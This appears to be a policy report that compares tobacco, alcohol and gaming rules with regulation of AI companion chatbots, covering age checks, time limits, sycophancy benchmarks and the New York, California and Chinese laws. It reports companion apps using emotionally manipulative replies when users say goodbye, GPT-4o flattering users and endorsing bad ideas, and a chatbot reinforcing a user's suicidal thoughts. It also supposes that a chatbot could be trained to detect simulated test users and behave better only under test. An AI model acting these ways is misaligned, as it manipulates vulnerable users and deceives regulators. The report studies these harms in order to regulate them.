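Hawaii became the first state to raise its tobacco age to 21, in January 2016, and 16 more followed before a federal law did the same nationwide in December 2019. Bryan and colleagues compared changes in smoking in these states with changes elsewhere over the same years. Among people aged 18 to 20, the share who had smoked in the past month fell by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points more in the states that raised the age. Tests on people aged 21 and over, whom the laws did not affect, supported the conclusion that the laws caused the drop. Smoking also fell among 16- and 17-year-olds, who were already too young to buy cigarettes but could no longer rely on 18-year-old friends to buy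 them.

*US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* calls a later version of this study the strongest evidence on the subject and converts its result to a 34% fall in smoking at ages 18 to 20 (confidence interval 15% to 53%). Most tobacco policies have much smaller effects. Other studies are less encouraging. In *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024) collected 34 estimates of these laws' effects. Sixteen showed a significant benefit, 14 showed no significant effect and one showed more smoking. They rate the evidence as moderate for people aged 18 to 20 and low for younger teenagers.

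*Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pooled four of the better-designed studies, covering ages 11 to 20, and found a fall of only one percentage point, which could be chance. It also describes a study that found less smoking in states that licensed tobacco shops and penalized illegal sales, but no average effect across all states. In Needham, Massachusetts, which raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005, the benefit faded after five years.

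Surveys may exaggerate the benefit if 19-year-olds become less willing to admit to smoking once shops can't legally sell to them. But Davies and colleagues also found moderately good evidence that cigarette sales fell, and sales figures don't rely on people reporting their own smoking.

### The drinking age and road deaths

The evidence on alcohol is stronger, partly because states have both lowered and raised the drinking age. Many lowered it in the 1970s, and all had raised it to 21 by 1988, after Congress threatened to withhold highway money. According to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, alcohol-related crashes rose by 10% when states lowered the age and fell by an average of 16% among people under 21 when states raised it. *Preventing Impaired Driving* counts 29 studies of the age increases, 20 of which found significantly fewer crashes and crash deaths in this age group.

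*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) compared death rates just below and just above the legal drinking age of 21. People a month short of 21 are much like people a month over it, except that the older group can buy alcohol legally, so alcohol is the likely cause of any jump in deaths at exactly 21. At that age, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and the death rate rose by 9%. Deaths from motor accidents rose by 14% and suicides by 15%.

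A lower drinking age might just move this jump to an earlier birthday. *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives* (2008) argues that the apparent benefit of a higher age came mostly from a few states that adopted it early, and that the benefit did not last even there. But people who grew up in states with a drinking age of 21 also drank less between 21 and 25, which suggests that the limit did more than delay drinking.

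The limit did this even though teenagers could still get alcohol easily, as Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar (1996) note in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*. One night of drinking can end in a crash, so every night without alcohol removes some risk. But most of the suspected harms of AI companions build up over months, and a teenager who gets around an age limit twice a week may still become attached.

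### Limits on place and time

Smokers often associate cigarettes with particular places, such as a bar or the back door of an office. A smoking ban forces them to go outside or wait, and some lose the habit. Germany's states banned smoking in bars and restaurants at different times in 2007 and 2008, which let Silke Anger and colleagues (2011) compare people already under a ban with people who were not. Average smoking did not change. But people who often went out to bars and restaurants, and whose routines the ban therefore interrupted, became less likely to smoke and smoked less.

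Limits on sales hours make drinkers plan ahead. In March 2010 the German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped shops and petrol stations from selling alcohol between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. People could still buy alcohol earlier in the evening or drink in a bar. Jan Marcus and Thomas Siedler (2015) compared hospital records there with those in other states and found that alcohol-related admissions of teenagers and young adults fell by about 7%. Apparently, many people did not stock up before sales stopped for the night.

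Place limits are hard to apply to AI companions because people carry them on their phones. Schools can block chatbots on their own networks and devices, but a teenager's bedroom probably matters more, and only parents can make rules there. Time limits look easier to apply, because a company can block replies after a certain hour. Two countries have tried this with video games.

### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

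From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Jiyun Choi and colleagues (2018) used a national survey to compare adolescents covered by the curfew with slightly older ones, and found no practically meaningful reduction in internet use. Children could log in with a parent's identity number, and the curfew left out most phone games, which became more popular during those years. The government ended the curfew at the start of 2022.

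In November 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of gaming a day, or three hours on holidays. It also tied game accounts to real names, which should have made the limits harder to evade. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 7 billion hours of play on Chinese accounts and found no sign that heavy gaming became less common after the limits took effect. Accounts were slightly more likely to show heavy play in any given week. The data did not include players' ages, so an increase among adults could have hidden a decrease among minors.

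In 2021 China cut its limit on minors' online gaming to one hour a day, allowed only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, then reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2021, compared with 6.4% a year earlier. The true fall was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a child who plays on a grandparent's account is counted as an adult.

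### Australia's social media age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is tracking the results for two years in a sample of more than 4,000, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). After three months, more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%.

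That is a relative fall of about a fifth, which would be a good result for a tobacco policy. But a child who loses an account can still watch videos without one or use someone else's. Most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). A child who has to hide an account may also be slower to tell a parent when something goes wrong on it.

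The regulator blamed the platforms for weak age checks. In a commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31% of the children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and close to half of those said they could pass as over 16. On these figures, the scans would have stopped about one child in six.

The government defended the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in one respect, since drinking ages also reduce drinking without ending it. Three months is early to judge a law whose supporters hope that younger children will never start using social media.

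*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. Children who lose their accounts might turn to AI companions, but most children stayed on social media, so few had extra time to fill.

### California's limits for minors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if they could foresee certain harmful behaviour, according to an analysis by the California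 Legislature.

The text of the new law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18:

- A single continuous session can last no more than one hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day chatting with a company's companion chatbots.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones, although users aged 16 and over can reopen saved chats.

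Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a child whose parents never link one keeps the limits until turning 18. This may frustrate some 17-year-olds, but it means the protections don't depend on parents switching them on. The law also restricts what chatbots can say to minors, for example by requiring reasonable measures against romance and excessive flattery.

The time limits have gaps. They apply to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and two more with another's. The law's definitions don't specify how long a break must last before a new session begins. The law also sets no curfew, so a child could use the full two hours after midnight, when it would disrupt sleep most.

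Two hours a day is also a lot, more than four times the average for even the heaviest user in MIT and OpenAI's trial of adults. The limit will mainly affect teenagers who spend whole evenings with a companion. They may need it most, but the evidence that cutting daily time reduces loneliness is weak. The one-hour limit on sessions could do more good, because it interrupts conversations that are becoming harmful. It could also interrupt a companion that is persuading a distressed teenager to call a helpline, so companies will need to handle such cases carefully.

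Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to also cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it defines companion chatbots by what they can do rather than how companies market them. This closes a large loophole, but an hour of help with chemistry homework could then use up half a child's daily allowance.

The law also deletes California's earlier rules for minors, including the reminder to take a break every three hours. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of the new protections don't begin until July. Unless companies keep the old reminders voluntarily, minors could have fewer protections for six months.

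The tobacco evidence suggests that enforcement will matter as much as the limits. California will require independent audits, but it will keep the reports confidential and publish only an annual summary from 2028. American states check tobacco shops by sending in teenagers to try to buy cigarettes. California could similarly open chatbot accounts that behave like a 14-year-old's and publish how often each company applies the limits.

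### Rules that block content or bar minors altogether

Australia's rules for companions concern content more than time. Since March 2026, an industry code administered by eSafety has required chatbot providers to check ages and keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) call such measures "locks and blocks". They consider Australia's version strong, with good ways to hold companies to account, but say it does too little about unhealthy relationships. A chatbot could follow every content rule and still make a child feel guilty for logging off. In October 2026, New York instead banned features that build emotional dependency in minors (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026).

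The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar minors from AI companions altogether. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. Their original version would require companies to verify the age of every user, including those with existing accounts, and a birthdate typed in by the user would not be enough. Congress has not enacted the bill.

In October 2025, while facing lawsuits from families, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, to take effect by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company said fewer than 10% of its users had identified themselves as minors.

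This could have been the most informative experiment so far on taking companions away from teenagers, but there are no good public data on what those teenagers did next. Presumably some claimed to be adults, some moved to other chatbots and some found other things to do. Researchers could still use Carpenter and Dobkin's method. If 17-year-olds can't use a companion and 18-year-olds can, comparing people just before and just after their 18th birthday would show whether access changes their sleep, loneliness or time with friends.

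### How companies check ages, and what it costs

Under California's law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most companies with apps will rely on a signal from the phone. From January 2027, another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and to send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The app never receives a passport or birthdate. But the signal is only as reliable as the age someone entered, and a child using a parent's old phone may be identified as an adult.

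Websites don't receive this signal, so companies will need another way to check age. Eichen and Leong explain that California's draft rules would accept face scans, government identification and cryptographic proofs that confirm only whether someone is a minor. The draft rejects self-declared ages. The standard may therefore be stricter for a teenager who opens a chatbot in a browser than for one who downloads the app.

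Face scans often misjudge people near the age limit. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software in 2024, the best program was off by about 3.1 years on average on a large set of visa photographs. If the errors follow a bell curve around the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. About 22% of 15-year-olds would then pass as 18 or over, and the same share of 21-year-olds would be judged under 18.

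A company can let fewer minors through by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Only 0.5% of 15-year-olds would then get through, but about 85% of 21-year-olds would have to show a document. Companies that sell age-estimation software report smaller errors for teenagers. With an average error of 1.3 years, about 3% of 15-year-olds would pass if the threshold were 18 instead of 25.

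Identity documents are more accurate but can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for age checks. A leak from a companion company could be worse if it connected people's names to their conversations about sex, illness or suicide. Some adults would stop using a companion rather than take that risk, including people who confide in a chatbot because it is anonymous.

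Software can also guess ages from how people write and when they log in, as OpenAI's does. Most adults then never need to show a document, but the company has to analyze everyone's behaviour. Even if a service with a billion adult users wrongly classified only 2% of them as minors, 20 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a chatbot designed for children.

### Would teenagers just move to other chatbots?

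Some children kept off a service by an age limit would move to another, as children in the Australian commercial survey moved to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids. But switching doesn't have to cancel the benefit, because getting around a rule takes effort and people who are only mildly interested often don't bother. After US states raised the legal age for buying tobacco, Bryan and colleagues found signs that more 18-year-olds borrowed e-cigarettes from others, yet fewer of them vaped overall.

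General-purpose chatbots are the easiest alternative to a companion app, but California's law should cover at least some of them. Downloadable models are harder to regulate because, as with a tax, there is no company to apply the rule. Few 13-year-olds run one now, but doing so is getting easier. Small, unregulated websites that run such models for their users are probably a bigger concern, because using them takes no technical skill and they may ignore the law.

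These alternatives may be worse. If a fifth of the teenagers barred from a supervised app moved to one that was five times as risky, the total harm would be the same as before. Nobody knows how many would move or how the risks compare. This is a reason to limit time on mainstream chatbots before banning them, since a teenager who can still talk for an hour has less reason to look for a website with no crisis protocol.

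### What about adults?

Age limits do not protect anyone over 18, and some of the most serious reported cases involve adults. Fraser and colleagues mention a Belgian father who died by suicide after a companion on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. They argue that vulnerability depends on people's circumstances and relationships as well as their age, and that companies should owe all their users a general duty of care.

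The research also offers little direct support for protecting only minors, because nearly all the experiments showing that companions increase attachment or distort judgment used adults. Legislators have assumed that teenagers are more susceptible, which is plausible but largely untested. The better argument for starting with minors is that adults have a stronger claim to make their own choices, and courts and voters tend to accept this.

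Adults could still choose their own limits. In a study of about 2,000 American smartphone users, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Over roughly three months, people with the tool used these apps for 22 minutes (about 16%) less per day. Setting a limit was optional, so the result suggests that many people want to use these apps less than they do.

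A law could require every companion to let users limit their own use, with a delay before they can undo the limit. This would need no age checks and would leave contented users alone. It would probably do less for people who don't see their use as a problem, and people may feel differently about limiting a companion they love than about limiting Instagram.

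## Can the product itself be made less habit-forming?

A developer can retrain a chatbot to encourage less attachment, and the change can reach every user within days. Rules against specific acts, such as pleading with someone who is trying to leave, look workable because testers can check for those acts. Rules against flattery or simulated friendship in general are harder to apply because people disagree about where ordinary friendliness ends. New York and China both adopted laws in 2026 that combine both kinds of rule.

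### What flavour bans did to smoking

Governments that regulate what goes into tobacco have mostly started with flavours. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes that taste of fruit, sweets or cloves, but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues (2017) found that teenagers were 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes after the ban than earlier trends predicted. But those who still smoked were 45% more likely to choose menthol, and teenagers' use of cigars rose by 34%. Use of any tobacco product therefore fell by only 6%.

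Canada banned menthol cigarettes nationwide in 2017. Janet Chung-Hall and colleagues (2022) followed smokers through the change and found that menthol smokers were about 7 percentage points more likely to quit than other smokers, but most menthol smokers switched to ordinary cigarettes. Christopher Carpenter and Hai Nguyen (2021) compared provinces that banned menthol at different times and found no overall fall in smoking. Akter and colleagues' review similarly found more quitting after flavour bans but no clear change in the number of smokers.

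Restricting flavours in a less harmful product can increase use of a more harmful one. Abigail Friedman and colleagues (2024) estimated that when American states restricted flavoured vapes, daily vaping among people aged 18 to 29 fell by 3.6 percentage points, but daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. Similarly, a rule that made mainstream companions dull could send some users to apps that ignore the rule.

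### Cigarettes with almost no nicotine

A stricter standard would remove most of the nicotine that makes cigarettes addictive. Eric Donny and colleagues (2015) tested this on 840 American smokers who had no plans to quit. For six weeks, one group smoked its usual brand, and six others received free cigarettes with different amounts of nicotine. The strongest contained 15.8 milligrams per gram of tobacco, about the normal amount, and the weakest contained 0.4.

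By the sixth week, people given the weakest cigarettes smoked 14.9 a day, compared with 21.3 for those given normal-strength cigarettes. The normal-strength group smoked more than before, apparently because the cigarettes were free, and this explains part of the gap. But the weakest-cigarette group also had fewer cravings, and 35% of them tried to quit in the month after the trial, compared with 17% of the normal-strength group.

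The main worry had been that smokers would compensate by smoking more or inhaling harder to get their usual dose. They had done this with "light" cigarettes, whose filters had tiny holes that let in air. The machines that measured nicotine drew in diluted smoke, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips. Cigarettes with 0.4 milligrams contain too little nicotine for compensation to work, and Donny and colleagues found little sign of it.

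Urine tests suggested that at least three quarters of people in the lowest-nicotine group also got nicotine from other cigarettes. In a longer trial by Dorothy Hatsukami and colleagues (2018), 1,250 smokers switched to very-low-nicotine cigarettes at once, stepped down to them monthly, or kept smoking normal ones. Switching at once reduced exposure to toxic smoke the most, but more people in that group dropped out. Overall, only 958 participants completed the 20 weeks.

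No country has yet enforced a limit this low. New Zealand passed one in 2022 that was due to begin in 2025, but a new government repealed it in early 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams per gram in January 2025, to take effect two years after a final rule. The European Union limits the nicotine in cigarette smoke to 1 milligram per cigarette, but it measures this with a machine, so the limit has the same weakness as the old "light" labels.

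### Why a chatbot is easier to change

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse plainly bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. To reverse a change to its cigarettes, a tobacco company would have had to change its factories and wait for shops to sell their stock.

OpenAI later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. The new version did well in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that such problems can block a launch. A law could require every company to test for sycophancy before release.

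The same case shows why companies may not do this on their own, since the update came from giving users what they rated highly. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the human preference datasets used to train models also reward sycophancy. Their attempts to reduce it by rewording prompts and further training had mixed results.

One simple method that looks promising is to have the model turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" would become "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that this reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. They tested it on debatable claims about subjects such as hobbies and health, so it might do less for someone describing a painful quarrel.

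Changing a companion quickly can also hurt people. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) reports that when OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in 2026, one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". A regulator could require companies to give notice before they change a companion's personality, except when the change is meant to stop dangerous behaviour.

Chatbots also have no single ingredient equivalent to nicotine. The closest candidate is relationship-seeking behaviour, but attachment peaks at a moderate level of it, so a simple limit could increase attachment by reducing the behaviour from a high level to a moderate one.

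### Which features could a standard target?

In their report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organization, Joshi and colleagues searched earlier research on websites, games and social media for dark patterns, which are designs that deceive or manipulate users. They found 37 that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five groups: misuse of data, misleading information, features that prolong use, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money.

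The list is a good source of candidates for a product standard, but it isn't evidence that each pattern does harm. Joshi and colleagues say some of the patterns are hypothetical, and others are very broad. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room, as a furniture shop would, and the report counts this as a dark pattern that gets people to reveal more than they intended.

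The best-measured pattern is emotional pressure when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 12% to 23% of conversations on three services, and in more than half of the longest conversations on some of those services.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people classified the app's reply. The researchers collected 200 of these replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, had none.

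The range from 0% to 59% suggests that a companion doesn't need this behaviour to function. But the researchers accessed Chai and Flourish, which had the lowest rates, through a programming interface, and their ordinary apps may behave differently.

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave or keep chatting. The table shows how long they stayed on average.

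| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Needing the user ("I exist solely for you") | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

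The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay out of enjoyment. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many people stayed polite. When a chatbot pretended to restrain one person, they offered to come back after 8 p.m.

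An extra 82 seconds is a large effect for one sentence, but it doesn't amount to a habit. Participants were paid, were new to the chatbot and talked to it only once. In a final experiment, manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company may lose little by banning such replies. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarizes the research, adds that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they noticed the attempt to manipulate them.

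Evidence on other features is thinner. Joshi and colleagues describe a blurred "romantic selfie" on Replika that a user could see only after paying. They also show a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break but puts "keep chatting" on a large black button and makes the alternative small and vague. A law that required break reminders without regulating their buttons would allow this design.

### Where does warmth end and manipulation begin?

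De Freitas and colleagues offer a fairly clear test for manipulation when a user tries to leave. A reply is manipulative if it comes after the user has signalled a wish to leave, appeals to an emotion, and tries to override that wish. A chatbot could still say "I hope you have a peaceful day" but not "Please don't leave, I need you!" The test depends on what the user has asked for, so nobody has to decide how affectionate a chatbot should be.

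The line is less clear for sycophancy. Telling someone that their feelings make sense is kind if they are bereaved, but may be harmful if they have lied to their partner. Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount of validation depends on context and culture, and leave open what a model should ideally do.

Consent could settle some of the difficult cases. Joshi and colleagues recommend leaving role play and simulated emotion off until the user turns them on. An adult could still choose a jealous fictional boyfriend, but the app wouldn't present one to someone who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. Consent works less well for people who are already attached, and many users would turn the features on immediately.

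### How would a regulator test a chatbot?

#### Tests for sycophancy

ELEPHANT is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the replies. It compares replies from 11 models with human ones. Another model, GPT-4o, judges whether each reply shows a particular kind of sycophancy, and the score is the model's rate minus the human rate. On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user's feelings 72% of the time and humans 22%, a score of 50 percentage points. Models also avoided giving direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for humans.

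A chatbot might side with a user because of unusual moral standards rather than sycophancy. To rule this out, the researchers took 1,591 disputes and asked each model about each side separately. In one, a mother had called her daughter young and stupid, and the daughter then refused to help her. GPT-4o told each of them that she was not in the wrong. On average, models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes.

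This two-sided test is harder to game than most, but a company could still pass it with a bad product. The score counts only the disputes in which the model clears both sides, so a chatbot that told everyone they were wrong would get a zero, the best possible score. A regulator should also count how often the model blames both sides, and keep some prompts secret because companies can train their models on published ones.

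Measured sycophancy also depends on how the prompts are worded. Dubois and colleagues wrote 40 questions and rewrote each as statements expressing different degrees of confidence. Sycophancy was close to zero for the questions and 24 percentage points higher for the statements. It rose further when users said they were convinced. A company that tested its chatbot only on questions could therefore truthfully report almost no sycophancy.

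Sycophancy scores also depend on which model judges the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher scores than GPT-5 did, so a legal pass mark would have to specify the judge model. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters at least 83% of the time, which is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of replies but not for fining a company over a single reply.

Newer models seem to be improving. After allowing for the choice of judge, Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, less sycophantic than GPT-4o, from 2024. But companies had released newer models by the end of 2026, and these scores don't apply to them. A regulator would need to repeat the tests with every major update, since the GPT-4o incident shows how much one update can change a model's behavior.

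#### Tests for companionship

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how models respond when users treat them as companions. They drew 31 types of behaviour, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, from 53 Reddit posts, and used language models to write 368 messages based on those behaviours. A judge model then rated each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as claiming feelings, and for traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting human support.

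Kaffee and colleagues tested four models, and all of them encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. The researchers are most concerned that boundaries weakened when users seemed vulnerable, though the pattern differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when they described anxiety or grief.

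A company could improve its boundary score on INTIMA by adding a stock disclaimer to each reply. One Gemma-3 reply included both a disclaimer that, as an AI, it doesn't experience things as humans do and a statement that the user's gratitude had brightened its day. Like reminders that a chatbot is an AI, such disclaimers would probably not protect users. INTIMA also counts follow-up questions as attempts to retain the user, so a company could score better if its chatbot asked a grieving person no questions.

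#### Long conversations and usage data

Both benchmarks consist mostly of single messages, but attachment develops over weeks. A better test would use simulated people who return every day, gradually reveal more about themselves and sometimes try to leave. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) comes closer by applying INTIMA's ratings to conversations in which invented personas disclose personal matters. Its three judge models each gave a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen at random among the three possible ratings. Models that agree can still make the same mistake, so humans should check a sample of the ratings.

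Simulated users may not behave like lonely people, and a company could train its chatbot to recognize when a user is simulated. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Regulators can make detection harder by testing the ordinary app through ordinary accounts without telling the company.

Usage data come from real people, so they are harder to fake. A regulator could ask how long users stay after saying goodbye, how many talk past midnight, and how both figures changed after each update. California's independent audits could collect this data. But a company could choose a flattering period or count one long conversation as several short ones. Long use also doesn't prove harm, so these figures are most useful for deciding which features to investigate.

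### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not do the following with a user under 18:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present replies as its own opinions or as emotional appeals
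- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- raise the user's emotions unprompted
- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
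- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds a conversation, including general-purpose ones. It exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else. Companies must check a user's age before providing any of these features, so an adult in New York who skips the check should get the version for minors. The law may therefore change chatbots for many adults too.

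The law forbids emotional appeals such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", but it may not cover "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the message that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. That message contains no obvious flattery or emotion, and the ban on putting engagement first applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail.

There is only weak evidence that the memory rule would make chatbots less engaging, since memory made no detectable difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The rule does protect privacy, but read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from considering that a child had talked about suicide the day before. The attorney general could add an exception through regulations, if the law allows one.

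#### Are the terms too vague?

Industry groups opposed the bill. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that businesses can't tell in advance whether a reply counts as flattery or simulated companionship. It warned that the bill would effectively end personalized AI tutoring and push minors towards unregulated apps. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* also objected that an earlier version would cover educational and research tools.

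Legislators then broadened one of the disputed terms. The version that CCIA criticized banned chatbots from prioritizing flattery "over the user's safety". The final law bans flattery and sycophancy without that condition and defines neither term. A cautious company might therefore stop its chatbot from saying "brilliant" to a pupil who solves a hard equation.

Less partisan observers share some of this concern. Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. She adds in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that this could complicate enforcement.

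Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, replied to the opposition that lawmakers could no longer tell parents they weren't taking children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. His reply gives a reason to act but doesn't explain what flattery means. A better answer is that the attorney general, whose office helped write the bill, can issue detailed rules. Broad terms also make evasion harder. When the United States banned a precise list of cigarette flavours, teenagers switched to menthol and cigars.

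Still, companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't say whether each message counts as a separate violation. Until the attorney general publishes examples, some companies may find it safer to bar minors. The law's vague terms could also cause problems in court if judges treat chatbot replies as protected speech.

### China's measures and the EU's general rules

China's rules apply to adults as well. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. Work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they do this too.

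| | New York | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections | Minors, and adults who haven't passed an age check | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and the elderly |
| Flattery | Banned | Banned if it is excessive, causes dependence and damages relationships |
| Virtual partners for minors | Banned | Banned |
| Leaving a conversation | Emotional appeals banned | The chatbot must stop when asked |
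| Highest fine | $25,000 per violation | About $30,000 |

China's rule on ending conversations is the better product standard. Companies must provide an easy way out and may not obstruct a user's exit by continuing the conversation. The rule would cover a companion's hint that it has one more thing to share, and a regulator could use De Freitas and colleagues' method to check compliance.

The rule on flattery has a higher threshold than New York's. It forbids catering to users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a full Japanese translation). All of this would be difficult to prove for one user. Companies also may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or induce addiction, but a chatbot that became sycophantic by accident would not break this rule.

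The measures require companies to show users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and to assess a service's safety before launch. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, which could help officials spot products with unusually heavy use. The fines are tiny for a large company, but the government can also shut a service down. App stores must check that companies have done their assessments.

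In *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, Sofi (2026) praised an earlier draft of the Chinese rules for regulating how chatbots interact, while American laws relied on disclosure. New York's law has since narrowed that difference. Sofi also warned against copying the Chinese rules wholesale, because they include political censorship. The same article of the final measures bans both flattery and content that goes against "socialist core values".

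*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese academic journal, also raises the problem of vagueness, arguing that the measures need to define more clearly which services they cover and who is responsible for those services. It proposes combining a general definition with a list of examples. This approach would also suit New York, where a list of permitted phrases could help companies as much as a list of banned ones.

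The European Union has no design rule specifically for companions. Jan Krikke points out in Asia Times that the EU's AI Act relies on general provisions, such as a ban on manipulative practices. That ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and keeping someone talking for another minute is unlikely to qualify. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could deal with addictive design more directly.

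## What can lawsuits do, and what can companies and courts block?

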